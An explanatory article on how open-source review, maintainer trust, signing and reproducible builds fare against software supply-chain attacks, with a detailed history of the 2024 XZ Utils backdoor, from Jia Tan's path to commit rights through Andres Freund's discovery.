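# Open-source code review and maintainer trust as a defence against software supply-chain attacks

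## What stands between a stranger's code and the computers that run it?

Source code is the text that programmers write, and in open-source software anyone may read, copy and change it. Volunteers write and maintain much of this software, and companies and governments build on it. A single application can include dozens or hundreds of open-source components, most of which its developers have never read. Software supply-chain attacks exploit this by getting harmful code into something the victim already trusts and installs, instead of breaking into the victim's computer. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) classifies the ways of doing this into 107 attack vectors and matches them to 33 safeguards. A later version, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), lists 117 vectors.

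The best-known recent supply-chain attack placed a backdoor (a hidden way in) in XZ Utils, a compression tool widely used on Linux. It came to light in March 2024, after the account behind it had contributed helpfully for more than two years. The attack left many people wondering how well the ordinary routines of open-source work protect against such attacks. A harmless change goes through the same routines, so following one shows how they work.

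### From patch to user

Suppose a small library (ready-made code that other programs use) handles dates but fails on 29 February, and someone with a new account writes a four-line fix. The project keeps its code in a public repository, an online store that records every change. A stranger can copy the code but not alter the original, so the contributor makes the fix in a copy and opens a pull request. A pull request is like a suggested edit in a shared document, which a maintainer can accept or refuse. Maintainers decide what enters the project and what it releases.

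Nobody checks who the contributor is. Git, the program that most projects use to track changes, does not make users prove their identity. Hosting sites such as GitHub require logins, but a login shows only that somebody has the credentials for the account. At this stage, the code does go through the project's build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes it. The tests will show whether 29 February now works and whether the fix broke anything else, but only if someone has written tests for those cases.

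The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change before it goes in. The reviewer can see the four lines, the explanation that came with them and the account's public activity, but intent is much harder to judge. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of twelve people from six US government agencies. Participants noted that a deliberate flaw can look the same as a well-known programming mistake, which gives its author an excuse. Even so, the 17 security experts surveyed by Ladisa and colleagues gave review of proposed changes the highest usefulness rating of all 33 safeguards, 4.6 out of 5. This is probably because harmful code in the source reaches every user, however they obtain the software.

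If the reviewer is satisfied, a maintainer merges the fix. Maintainers have commit rights, meaning that they can change the code directly. A project can set its repository to refuse any change that a second person has not approved. However, *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) examined the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries and found that only 9.0% of the packages had full review of every update. One person can also get around a two-person rule by proposing a change from one account and approving it from another. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way to users, lists this as a threat.

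Users seldom take code straight from the repository. For a library written in C, they usually get a release tarball, an archive of source files that a maintainer publishes for each version. GitHub generates one automatically from the repository, but maintainers of C projects commonly upload their own, with build files added for convenience. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, checked about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on and found that only 10 used the automatic archive. Someone who has read the whole public repository may therefore not have read the code that Debian builds.

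JavaScript, Python, Ruby and Rust developers mostly publish to a package registry such as npm or PyPI, which is something like an app store for software components. The registry keeps its own copy of the code, which can differ from the code in the repository. Imtiaz and Williams found that 20.1% of updates contained at least one file with no counterpart in the repository. They explain these as files that a program generated or that somebody included by accident, but a reviewer working from the repository would not have seen them.

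A release can come with a signature and a provenance record. A signature is a cryptographic mark that shows which key or identity approved the file, and any later change to the file breaks the match. Anyone who holds the key can sign, whether or not they are honest. Provenance is a signed record of which source and which build system produced the package. In samples of regularly updated packages from September 2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on at least one release for only 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages. Provenance also doesn't guarantee that the code is safe. The SLSA specification, which covers provenance, states that it does not address producers who intentionally make malicious software.

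Many Linux users get the library from a distribution such as Debian or Fedora, which collects software from thousands of projects, builds it and delivers it under its own signature. Debian's packagers meet in person and check each other's identity documents before the project accepts a new signing key. This verifies the packager's identity, but whoever wrote the four-line fix remains anonymous. Vu, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven maintainers from five distributions for *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions*. The maintainers said they relied mainly on signing, which they regarded as a partial defence, and on reproducible builds. Only one of the five distributions, Wolfi, actively scanned packages for malware. Some maintainers also said that their slow, staged releases offered protection by leaving time for scrutiny.

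Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical result. If several parties rebuild a package and one copy differs, something went wrong in that build. But if an attacker tampered with the source tarball before the build, everyone who builds from it gets the same compromised package and the results match.

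Last, the user's package manager, which fetches and updates software, installs the new version, often automatically. It can verify signatures, and some package managers can compare a release's publication records with those of earlier versions. A difference is a reason for a person to look, but Santos-Grueiro stresses that it proves neither an attack nor the maintainer's approval. Hardly anyone reads the code at this point. Experts surveyed by Ladisa and colleagues gave manual source code review the highest cost rating of any safeguard, 4.8 out of 5. In *Trusting code in the wild* (2023), Rust developers said they were most likely to review a package before adding it for the first time, and might not look at later updates. The four lines now run on the computers of people who don't know the contributor and may well not know the library.

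### Three routes for an attacker

An attacker can earn a trusted position on this path, steal one, or tamper with the machinery that turns source code into packages. (The commonest trick in package registries, a harmful package whose name resembles a popular one, needs none of these. The victim simply installs the wrong thing.)

Contributors, including anonymous ones, earn trust through a run of useful work and may eventually become maintainers. A patient attacker can do the same for months or years before misusing the access. Most of the later checks can then pass without any forgery. The signature is valid because the project gave this person the authority to sign, and the provenance record may be accurate. The remaining defence is that someone else may read the harmful change and understand it, or notice its effects.

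Stealing a maintainer's credentials is quicker than earning trust. Anyone who obtains a maintainer's password also gains the maintainer's reputation, and Lins and colleagues point out that only the real maintainer can then recognise the false commits. An attacker who has a publishing token, a stored credential for uploading releases, can bypass the repository and its reviewers. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents of stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026, and in six of them the attacker held only a token. Release records are more useful against stolen credentials than against earned trust, because a package uploaded by hand can lack the provenance that the project's releases normally carry.

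An attacker who abuses the build pipeline adds something to the finished package without changing its source code, so code reviewers have nothing to find. The SolarWinds attack, which reached about 18,000 customers of a commercial product, worked this way. Built packages are also harder to inspect than source code, especially in languages where the build turns readable text into machine instructions. However, an independent rebuild from the same source would differ from the tampered package. Of the main types of attack that Ladisa and colleagues asked 134 developers about, this was the least familiar, known to 64% of them, compared with 90% for the most familiar.

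An attacker can combine these routes. A maintainer who earned the position may also control the pipeline, and can then publish harmful code with all the usual records. An attacker could also bribe an established maintainer, which Lins and colleagues note may become cheaper than creating a false one.

### Why a stranger gets the closer reading

Reviewers' time is scarce. The Linux kernel's *Documentation subsystem maintainer entry profile* warns contributors that the subsystem has only one maintainer, who does the work in their own time. The kernel's guide for *Feature and driver maintainers* says that one area may contain a hundred drivers (programs that operate particular devices), and that the people in charge of it cannot wait long for specialist reviewers to answer. Many contributors are also strangers to the project. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a count in which casual contributors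 made up 48.98% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects and made 1.73% of the commits.

Maintainers therefore use a contributor's reputation to decide how much attention to give a patch. A colleague whose previous 99 patches were sound has shown competence, knows the project's conventions and will probably be around to fix what breaks, while a newcomer has yet to show any of this. Reading the newcomer's patch line by line and only glancing at the colleague's hundredth makes sense if the aim is to catch honest mistakes, which most bad patches presumably are.

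Many developers say that who wrote a change affects how carefully they review it. *Are We on the Same Page?* (2025) found that familiarity was the bias open-source participants reported most often, and one maintainer said that pull requests from familiar contributors go through quickly "without the same scrutiny". Among the Rust developers in *Trusting code in the wild*, 50.5% said that the reputation of a component's developers always or often affected how carefully they reviewed changes to it, and 25.9% said it rarely or never did. Ignoring reputation does not make people more careful, though. In a later survey with the same main title, *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), respondents chose a level of review for each of several contributors. Those who gave the same answer for everybody saw no need for any review in 37% of cases, compared with 19% for those who distinguished between contributors,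 although the latter were more likely to skim.

*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 37 students as they reviewed six patches, each labelled as the work of a senior or a junior developer. The label changed where the students looked but made no significant difference to their performance, and they did not report that it influenced their judgement. This is only weak evidence against what maintainers say about their own habits, because a job title on a stranger's patch is a poor substitute for years of working together. It does suggest that reviewers may not notice when an author's reputation affects how they read code.

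A patient attacker has good reason to seek the lighter review that maintainers give to contributors they trust. Submitting good patches earns that trust, and maintainers can't tell from the patches why their author wrote them.

### Friction and prevention

There are good reasons to rely on these checks. An outsider, whether a person or an AI system that opens pull requests by itself, starts without a record and must do useful work in front of people who know the code before anyone grants commit rights. Many people can read that code, and an old maxim holds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Releases also leave records that investigators can go back to. Participants in the meeting that Hamer and colleagues describe noted that anyone can inspect open-source work even when its author is unknown, whereas buyers of commercial software know the vendor but cannot see the work. Lins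 and colleagues add that similar attacks are possible on closed code, and that openness lets a wide range of experts join an investigation. On this view an AI system faces the same obstacles as any other newcomer, and some rules already cover it. SLSA, for example, calls for two people to review changes from automated accounts too.

A participant at the same meeting disputed the point about many readers, saying that no one is really looking. Records have the same weakness, since somebody will find a mismatch between a package and its source only by comparing the two.

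How useful a check is also depends on whether it is expected to add friction or to prevent an attack. Friction makes an attack slower, more expensive or more likely to be noticed, but still possible. Prevention means the attack cannot succeed while the check works. A bicycle lock adds friction, because a thief with the right tool and enough time can still steal the bicycle. A daily limit on a bank card prevents a single withdrawal above that limit, whoever is holding the card, but only slows a thief who withdraws money every day.

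Most checks between a patch and its users prevent a narrow set of attacks and at most slow the rest. Requiring approval for every change stops someone with a single stolen account from merging code alone, as long as they cannot switch the rule off. It is only a nuisance to an attacker who controls two accounts and can use one to approve the other's changes. Mandatory signatures stop people who have no key, but not a malicious maintainer who has one.

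Making attacks harder and slower may be enough. Lins and colleagues argue that security mostly works by raising the cost of an attack relative to the possible gain, and delay gives other people time to notice. But the deterrent effect depends on the attacker. Two years of unpaid maintenance would put off most thieves but would be a small expense for an intelligence service. The effect needs to be reassessed for AI agents that can write patches around the clock.

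## How did the xz attacker get past every check?

Lasse Collin designed the XZ file format with some help between 2005 and 2008 and went on maintaining XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. XZ Utils includes a library, liblzma, which other programs load to compress or unpack data. Contributors sent proposed changes to a small public mailing list, where Collin read them and decided which to merge.

Whoever planted the backdoor used the name Jia Tan, and may have been one person or several. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's public actions. After the attack, Collin reread Jia Tan's commits (recorded changes to the code) and published notes on them on the website of Tukaani, the group of projects that includes XZ Utils. Where the timeline and the notes differ about who did what, Collin's notes are usually the better guide because he was there.

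### Fourteen months to commit rights

On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent the mailing list a first patch, which added a settings file for text editors. A second patch a month later fixed what looked like a problem with reproducible builds, and others followed that Cox considers harmless even in hindsight. On 7 February 2022, Collin merged the first commit under Jia Tan's email address. It added missing safety checks to the library.

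Other people began to complain on Jia Tan's behalf, using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens. On 22 April 2022, Kumar wrote that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already merged four of them. On 19 May, Ens asked whether the Java version of XZ still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for the delays and said that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role. Between 27 May and 22 June, Kumar and Ens sent five more messages. Kumar said that nothing would improve without a new maintainer, and Ens suggested that Collin give up one of the two versions. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that his capacity was limited and XZ was an unpaid hobby project. On 29 June he described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

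Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online, even in data that hackers have leaked from other sites. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) found no direct link between Jia Tan and the other accounts, so the case against those accounts rests on how they behaved and whom it helped.

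The pressure may well have worked, as Cox concludes, but Collin brought up a bigger role for Jia Tan in his first reply to Ens, before most of the messages arrived. He cited the help he was already getting and his own lack of time. An overstretched maintainer has good reason to share the work with a capable volunteer, and the emails may only have sped up Collin's decision. If so, ignoring pressure from strangers would not have protected the project, because Collin would still have given Jia Tan the role.

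Collin handed over the work gradually. By late September 2022 Jia Tan was telling the mailing list what the next big release would contain, and at the end of November Collin changed the address for bug reports from his own to one that reached them both. On 30 December, 14 months after sending the first patch, Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, which is the first clear sign of commit rights.

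### A year of useful work

Throughout 2023, Jia Tan did the normal work of a maintainer, looking after translations and the build pipeline, answering users' questions and announcing releases. Collin's notes on these commits are mostly just "OK", with some ordinary complaints about a fellow programmer's work. He fixed a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests, reverted a change he disliked, and reluctantly accepted some additions that he still thinks are useless.

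Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to 18 March 2023, when version 5.4.2 came out. But according to the Tukaani notes, Jia Tan signed the tag (a label that marks a version in the repository), while Collin made and signed the tarball that people downloaded. Przymus and Durieux put the first release in December 2022, which fits neither account. Jia Tan made the tarballs for five later versions, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin has since checked all five and found nothing malicious.

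On 22 June 2023 a contributor called Hans Jansen sent two patches that changed how liblzma starts up. The library calculates checksums to detect damaged data, and the patches let it choose the fastest checksum function available on the processor as a program loads. Collin reworked the final commit and Jia Tan merged it. Eight months later the backdoor relied on this feature to run its own code early.

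Przymus and Durieux leave open whether Jansen was an accomplice or an honest contributor whose work was useful to the attacker. The evidence leans towards an accomplice. Cox found no other trace of Jansen online until March 2024, when someone using the same name asked Debian to adopt the backdoored version. But the feature itself was harmless. Collin removed it after the attack because it added a good deal of code for little benefit, and he noted that he was not removing it for security reasons.

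### Two releases in two weeks

The malicious work in the xz repository began in January 2024, and the backdoor itself went in a month later. Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January. A log posted by oogali (2024), in *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests*, confirms that Jia Tan added two test files for RISC-V, a type of processor, that day. This was the earliest of the eight commits that Collin (2024) reverted when he removed the backdoor in April, and he describes it in his review notes as the first one preparing for the backdoor. Cox's timeline begins the attack on 23 February, when the files holding the backdoor's main code arrived.

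On 24 February Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, and two days later Debian added it to "unstable", its collection of the newest packages. Within ten days testers were reporting errors. Jia Tan replaced the hidden code and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March, then pressed distributions to adopt it. Debian did so on 27 March. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same. That day Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer investigating slow logins, privately warned Debian and other distributions. He published his findings on 29 March.

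The operation lasted two years and five months. Przymus and Durieux give 2.6 years, but the dates they use, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are 2.4 years apart.

### How the backdoor worked

The attacker kept the backdoor in two parts. The larger part was compiled and then scrambled code, hidden in files that looked like test data. A compression library needs many strange and damaged files for testing, so these did not stand out in the public repository, and they did nothing on their own. The smaller part was an addition to a build script. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports finding this addition only in the release tarballs. When someone built the software from a tarball, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into liblzma, but building from the repository produced a library without the backdoor.

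The script also took effect only on 64-bit Linux for the most common kind of processor, with the usual compiler, and only during the building of a package for Debian, Fedora or a related distribution. Freund thought the last condition was probably there to hinder investigators. A developer who compiled a separate copy of the library to test it would usually have found nothing wrong.

The attacker targeted the SSH server, the program that lets administrators log in to a computer remotely. The standard version, OpenSSH, doesn't use liblzma. But Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified it to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. The modified server loaded the library libsystemd, which in turn loaded liblzma, so code from a file compressor ran inside the program that controls logins. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not make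 this modification, so the route did not exist there.

Once in the server's memory, the backdoor had to act early, because soon after starting, a program locks the table that records where its borrowed functions are. The function-selection feature from June 2023 runs just before the table is locked, and the backdoor used that moment to replace a function that checks cryptographic keys during a login with its own code. The server then behaved normally for everyone except a visitor who held one particular secret key, who could run any command on the machine without logging in. According to Przymus and Durieux, the attacker could also log in with any password.

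Another criminal who discovered the backdoor could not have used it without the attacker's key. An administrator looking through failed logins would have had little to notice.

### Reviewers had good patches to read

Code review on the mailing list failed to stop Jia Tan because the patches sent there in 2021 and 2022 were sound. By the time Jia Tan added a hidden flaw, the project had moved most of its work to GitHub and Jia Tan could merge code alone, as The Intercept (2024) reported, so nobody else had to read the test files before they were merged.

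If a rule had required a second person's approval, that person would have seen the files but could not have read them, because they were compressed binary data, which looks like noise in a text editor. According to a note in the test folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of the files there by hand, byte by byte, and no more readable source existed. A reviewer could still have refused files that came without a program to generate them. In his message on removing the backdoor, Collin asks for such a program if the RISC-V tests are ever to return.

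The files were slightly odd because, as Freund wrote, no test in version 5.6.0 used them. According to the Tukaani notes, though, the project's test script automatically tries to decompress every file in the folder, so the new files did get a basic test without anyone writing one. Freund is right that no test needed them, but a developer watching the results would have seen them behave as expected.

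Reviewers also missed a change that was readable in the source code. A commit in late February disabled Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program may do, in copies of XZ Utils built with the build tool CMake. CMake checks whether Landlock is available by compiling a small test program. Somebody had put a full stop at the start of a line in that program, so it never compiled and CMake always treated Landlock as unavailable. This caused no crash or warning. The SSH backdoor did not need the change, and Cox could not work out what it was for.

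### The second maintainer did check

Collin's notes show that he did check some of Jia Tan's work. Before the release of version 5.4.5, he noticed that the tarball recorded the wrong owners and permissions for its files. The most likely cause was that Jia Tan had used the standard packaging command instead of the project's own, but Jia Tan would not admit to such a simple mistake, even though that would have ended the questions. Collin therefore built a tarball himself and compared the two. He found that the contents matched and let the release go ahead, which was the right decision because that tarball was clean.

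The same comparison on version 5.6.0 would probably have revealed the altered build script, but the script might not have caused alarm. Packaging adds several such scripts to every release, and their contents can vary with the version of the tools on the maintainer's computer. Jia Tan's altered script also had the same name as a legitimate one. There was less and less reason to look, since every earlier tarball from Jia Tan had been fine. Having two maintainers protects a project from one of them only if the other keeps checking that person's work. Collin had taken on help because he had too little time, and rebuilding every release to check on his helper would have used up much of the time he gained.

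Ordinary cooperation also gave the attacker cover. In January 2024, Collin mentioned a compression setting, the dictionary size, that affected the new RISC-V test files. The next day, Jia Tan replaced the files in a commit about dictionary size. Collin now thinks his remark gave Jia Tan a convenient excuse to update part of the backdoor.

Some events that looked sinister afterwards have ordinary explanations. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* says that Jia Tan edited the project's security policy to keep any discovery quiet. Collin says that he had asked for simpler forms for reporting problems, and that shortening the policy seemed reasonable too. Collin wanted people to wait 21 to 30 days before publishing a vulnerability, while Jia Tan wanted to keep the wait at 90. The longer wait would have suited someone protecting a backdoor, but many honest projects also use 90 days.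 On 20 March 2024, Collin sent the Linux kernel developers patches that named Jia Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's XZ code. The patches reached linux-next, where kernel developers test changes together, but never the main kernel. Cox sees no sign of bad intent on Collin's part.

Collin had kept sole control of the main Tukaani website and its original code server. Jia Tan could access only what was on GitHub, which from 19 January 2024 included the XZ Utils home page. This limited what Collin had to clean up afterwards, but it didn't limit the attack, because the project now published its releases on GitHub.

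### The alarms went to the attacker

OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that feeds open-source programs many malformed inputs to find crashes. On 20 March 2023 Jia Tan changed xz's OSS-Fuzz settings so that the reports went to Jia Tan's address. Google asked for confirmation and Collin gave it, as one would for a real co-maintainer. On 7 July Jia Tan switched off the function-selection feature in the OSS-Fuzz builds, saying it conflicted with another testing tool. Cox accepts that this change may have been innocent.

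These two changes probably made little difference, although commentators have emphasised them. The backdoor entered liblzma only when someone built a Debian- or Fedora-style package from a release tarball. A test build from the repository would not have contained a working backdoor, regardless of its settings or who received the reports.

Another tool, Valgrind, did detect the backdoor. It checks a running program for mistakes in how it uses memory. On 4 March 2024, Red Hat's testers began to see Valgrind errors in the function through which the backdoor started, because the hidden code was written for a different memory layout. They reported the problem to the project.

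In a commit on 8 March, Jia Tan blamed the problem on a quirk of the compiler, described the supposed quirk in convincing detail and claimed to fix it. Cox calls this an effective misdirection. Jia Tan made the real repair the next day by replacing two of the test files, on the pretext of making them easier for others to recreate. The function-selection feature had a genuine bug at the same time, which probably helped the deception. Gentoo users had been reporting crashes since 24 February, and on 5 March Jia Tan committed what seem to be proper fixes. Anyone following along would have seen a maintainer working quickly to fix problems in a new feature.

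In this case, testing detected a problem, but Red Hat's testers accepted the maintainer's false explanation for it. The maintainer is usually the person best placed to explain such a problem, and the testers had no reason to doubt what they were told.

### A valid signature on an official release

*xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), which Collin posted under his online name, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the tarballs for both backdoored versions. The signatures were valid, and Jia Tan had already signed five clean tarballs, so checking the signatures gave no hint of trouble.

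The people who package software for distributions received an official release from a known maintainer, with a valid signature. Like most releases of C software, it contained files that were not in the repository. A packager who compared the two would have found a list of extra files generated by packaging tools, with the attacker's altered script among them.

Packagers were also under some pressure. From 27 February, Jia Tan emailed Richard Jones, a Fedora packager, about getting the new version into Fedora 40. On 25 March Hans Jansen filed a request for Debian to move to 5.6.1, and other unfamiliar names wrote to support it, much as Kumar and Ens had done two years before. Debian updated two days later. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker timed the releases to get into an enterprise version of Red Hat due at the end of April, but the recorded lobbying points more to Fedora 40, Debian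 and Ubuntu as the targets.

According to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, the backdoored versions reached Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE and Arch Linux, as well as package collections such as Homebrew. They mostly reached only pre-release editions, which volunteers and testers run before the general public does. The distributions' slow release schedules therefore limited the damage, even though none of their packagers had spotted the problem.

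FreeBSD, an operating system separate from Linux, imported version 5.6.0 but never received the hidden code. *Revert "MFV* (Li, 2024) explains that FreeBSD's import process had already removed the test files. The developers left these files out because they had no use for them, not because they suspected XZ, and without them a build script had nothing to extract. This is a rare case of a routine step that would have prevented the attack outright rather than slowed it down. Collin has since changed the CMake build so that it still works if someone deletes the whole test folder first, which guarantees that nothing in the folder can affect the result.

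An unrelated change to systemd also nearly made the attack useless. On 29 February a developer who wanted systemd to load fewer libraries proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the SSH server would no longer have loaded the backdoor. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has suggested that the attacker saw this coming and rushed. Version 5.6.0 was already out by 29 February, but developers had mentioned the idea twice in late January, so he could be right. Rushing would also help to explain the Valgrind errors.

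### Eight commits out of hundreds

Przymus and Durieux studied Jia Tan's conduct as a software developer, whereas most earlier analysts had concentrated on the backdoor. They collected 1,020 commits from the project, 2,944 GitHub events (such as comments, reviews and pull requests) and 307 mailing list messages. They used a program to sort each changed line into code, documentation, tests or translations, and labelled the discussions by hand.

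They count eight malicious commits, all from 2024 and the same eight that Collin reverted. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, found 690 commits under Jia Tan's name, some of them counted more than once because the project keeps several versions of its code. An auditor opening Jia Tan's commits at random would have had roughly a 1% chance each time of picking a malicious one, and would then probably have seen an unreadable test file.

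Eight is a low count in one respect, because it leaves out the sabotage of Landlock, which Collin repaired separately. It also leaves out the altered build script, which was never in the repository. The trigger would have had nothing to extract without the test files, and without commit rights Jia Tan would have needed someone else to merge them. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan does not seem to have exploited commit rights in the attack, but they appear to mean that Jia Tan did not rewrite the project's history and that the trigger was only in the tarballs.

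Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan made more changes to documentation and translations than to code. They argue that this was an easy way to look active and committed without attracting close scrutiny. They suspect that Jia Tan used machine translation or copied from other projects, since few people know so many languages. But Collin writes in his notes that he compared the translation files with those of the volunteer group that supplies them, and found innocent causes for the differences, such as spacing fixes that translators had often agreed to.

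The study also found that eight new people appeared on a mailing list during the 2022 pressure campaign. The list had previously had 29 active users, and six of the eight wrote only during that period. Commits thanking someone for their help reached 65 that year, compared with a typical 16. To an outsider, this could easily have looked like a quiet project becoming active again, which to some extent it was.

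Przymus and Durieux suggest that software could detect unusual patterns, such as a contributor whose expertise changes quickly or who puts in far more time than others. They admit that keen, honest volunteers often show the same patterns. Projects like XZ badly need such volunteers, and very few of them are attackers, so a tool that flagged everyone who went from small fixes to running releases within 18 months would mostly flag the people who keep open source going. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied a single case with hindsight and could not see the private conversations in which Collin and Jia Tan settled much of their work.

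### Nobody knows who Jia Tan was

Within a week of the disclosure, TechCentral.ie's *Motivations behind XZ Utils backdoor may extend beyond rogue maintainer* (2024) reported rumours that a state was responsible. The Intercept found no indication either way at that point. An intelligence agency could easily have waited as long as the attacker did, but that doesn't point to any particular country.

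Most of the early detective work relied on time zones. Git records the local time of each commit and its offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). In Colomar's count, 676 of the 690 commits carry the offset UTC+8, which covers China, the Philippines and part of Siberia. These are weak evidence of location, because anyone can set a computer's clock to any zone. Of the other 14, ten carry UTC+3 and four carry UTC+2. They may reflect Collin's work, since he and Jia Tan sometimes recorded work in each other's names by agreement, and Collin's own commits carry UTC+2 in winter and UTC+3 in summer. Some people instead read them as slips that gave away a real location further west.

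No better lead has emerged since. In July 2026, both Mastronardi's book about the attack, *Half a Second* (2026), and FOSS Force (2026) still described the attacker as unidentified. Mastronardi argues that the attacker may never be identified.

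## Was the xz discovery luck, and how typical was the attack?

Andres Freund works for Microsoft on PostgreSQL, an open-source database, and had no role in XZ Utils or OpenSSH. He measured a half-second delay in his logins only after other oddities had made him suspicious, as he explained in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024). The popular version of the story wrongly has the delay prompting his investigation.

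### How Freund found the backdoor

The first clue came around 27 February 2024, three days after Jia Tan released version 5.6.0. Freund had updated some packages, and his automated tests of PostgreSQL began to fail with Valgrind errors. He tried to trace them, but the attacker had disguised the changes to the build process too well for him to find the cause in the time he had. He was also about to travel, so he set the tests to ignore the errors and hoped that a newer version would fix them.

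About a month later he was measuring a colleague's change to PostgreSQL, which slowed some queries by 1% or 2%. Measuring such a small difference requires an otherwise idle computer, but his kept showing short bursts of activity from the SSH server. The machine was reachable from the internet, where automated programs constantly try to guess passwords. The server should have used almost no processor time to reject these attempts. Freund had also switched off a feature that briefly speeds up the processor, which happened to make the bursts longer and easier to see.

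Freund ran a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. It showed time being spent in liblzma, which had no reason to be busy during a login, but it could not identify the functions that were running. He told Oxide and Friends (2024), a technology podcast, that this looked familiar but he could not at first remember why. Then he recognised the code from the Valgrind errors. His computer had kept a list of the commands he typed in February, so he could resume that work.

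The half-second delay became useful only later, as a quick way for Freund to tell whether the backdoor was active. In his disclosure, he reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the update and 0.807 seconds after it. He needed this test because the backdoor was not always active. It did nothing when he started the server by hand, and it was absent when he built the library from GitHub's automatic archive. Sometimes it disappeared when he rebuilt the package, and for a while he blamed Debian's packagers.

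Freund was sure within a few hours that something was wrong, but he needed a few more days to trace it to the official release. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February.

### A fluke for one person, less so for a crowd

Many people concluded that the discovery was lucky. In *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that the world "got really lucky" because an engineer had found the backdoor more or less by accident, weeks before it would have entered Debian and Red Hat's main products. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* took the same view. Freund largely agreed, writing as andresfreund in *A backdoor in xz* (2024) on the day of the disclosure that the discovery "Really required a lot of coincidences".

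One of those coincidences was a mistake by the attacker. The backdoor had to search for certain functions by name, and the attacker had disguised the list of names so thoroughly that each comparison took many steps. This caused most of the delay. Freund told Oxide and Friends that he probably wouldn't have noticed anything if the names had been less heavily disguised.

LWN also set out the view that somebody was fairly likely to find the backdoor, even though it was chance that Freund was the one who did. Open-source communities contain many curious developers, who have the source code and the tools to work out why a program behaves strangely. Freund needed both the code and the tools. He was also running Debian's unstable edition, which exists partly so that problems appear there before they reach everyone else.

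Both views can be right. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people run a pre-release system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing a symptom and tracing it to its cause. Any one person's success would be a fluke, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 63%. With 1,000 people, it falls to about 10%. The disagreement is therefore about how many capable people were using the early versions and how persistent they were, and nobody has measured either.

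The events of that month give some support to each side. At least two parties, Freund and Red Hat's testers, saw Valgrind errors. But neither found the cause then, because Freund silenced the warning and Red Hat's testers accepted Jia Tan's explanation. Noticing a symptom was evidently much easier than finding its cause. Version 5.6.1 then removed the Valgrind errors, leaving less for anyone else to notice.

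If the backdoor had reached the main editions of Debian or Red Hat, far more people would have been running it, and someone would probably have investigated the slow logins eventually. By then the attacker could have used it on a great many servers. Early-release editions give people a few weeks or months to find a problem before that happens, but they help only if someone finds it in that time.

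### The change that may have hurried the attacker

The attacker was running out of time anyway, because the systemd project was about to stop libsystemd loading liblzma automatically. The security developer who posts as Solar Designer (2024) quoted the original proposal in a reply to Freund's disclosure. The proposal's stated purpose was to shrink the small set of files that a computer loads at startup by leaving out rarely used compression libraries. Solar Designer wondered, as Beaumont did, whether the planned change had prompted the attacker to act faster.

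The proposal came too late to have hurried version 5.6.0, though the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* records mentions of the idea in January that could have done so. The proposal could have hurried version 5.6.1, which Jia Tan released four days after systemd accepted the change. But Collin's notes trace the preparations back to a commit of 22 January, a month before the files containing the backdoor were added, so the attack was probably coming soon anyway.

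Freund believes the attacker was in a hurry. He told the Oxide and Friends podcast that Jia Tan had added the test files that hid the backdoor less than a day before the release, and did not add a test that used them until the following version. He thought some of the techniques were excellent, but that less experienced people had then applied them where they were unnecessary. A team with more time might have noticed how slow the backdoor was.

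He argued on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that people trying to reduce the SSH server's dependencies, with no particular attack in mind, may have forced the attacker to release a slow backdoor. If he is right, the discovery was less accidental than it looks. His account is a good argument for removing unneeded dependencies, although nobody outside the operation knows its original schedule.

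The change to systemd would have closed this route but perhaps not every similar one. Lennart Poettering, a leading systemd developer, said that another common library, libselinux, can also load liblzma. Solar Designer checked a few systems and found that libselinux did not load it on them. He added that the login modules Poettering had in mind would have loaded too late for this backdoor, but that an attacker could have designed a different backdoor. Computers running older versions of systemd would also have remained exposed until they received the change.

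### How many attacks has nobody found?

Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher interviewed alongside Freund, wondered how many such attacks had gone undetected. Nobody can count them directly, but simple arithmetic shows what their number depends on.

If people find a fraction *d* of such attacks, there are roughly (1 − *d*)/*d* unknown attacks for each known one. That is about one if they find half of them, and about nine if they find a tenth.

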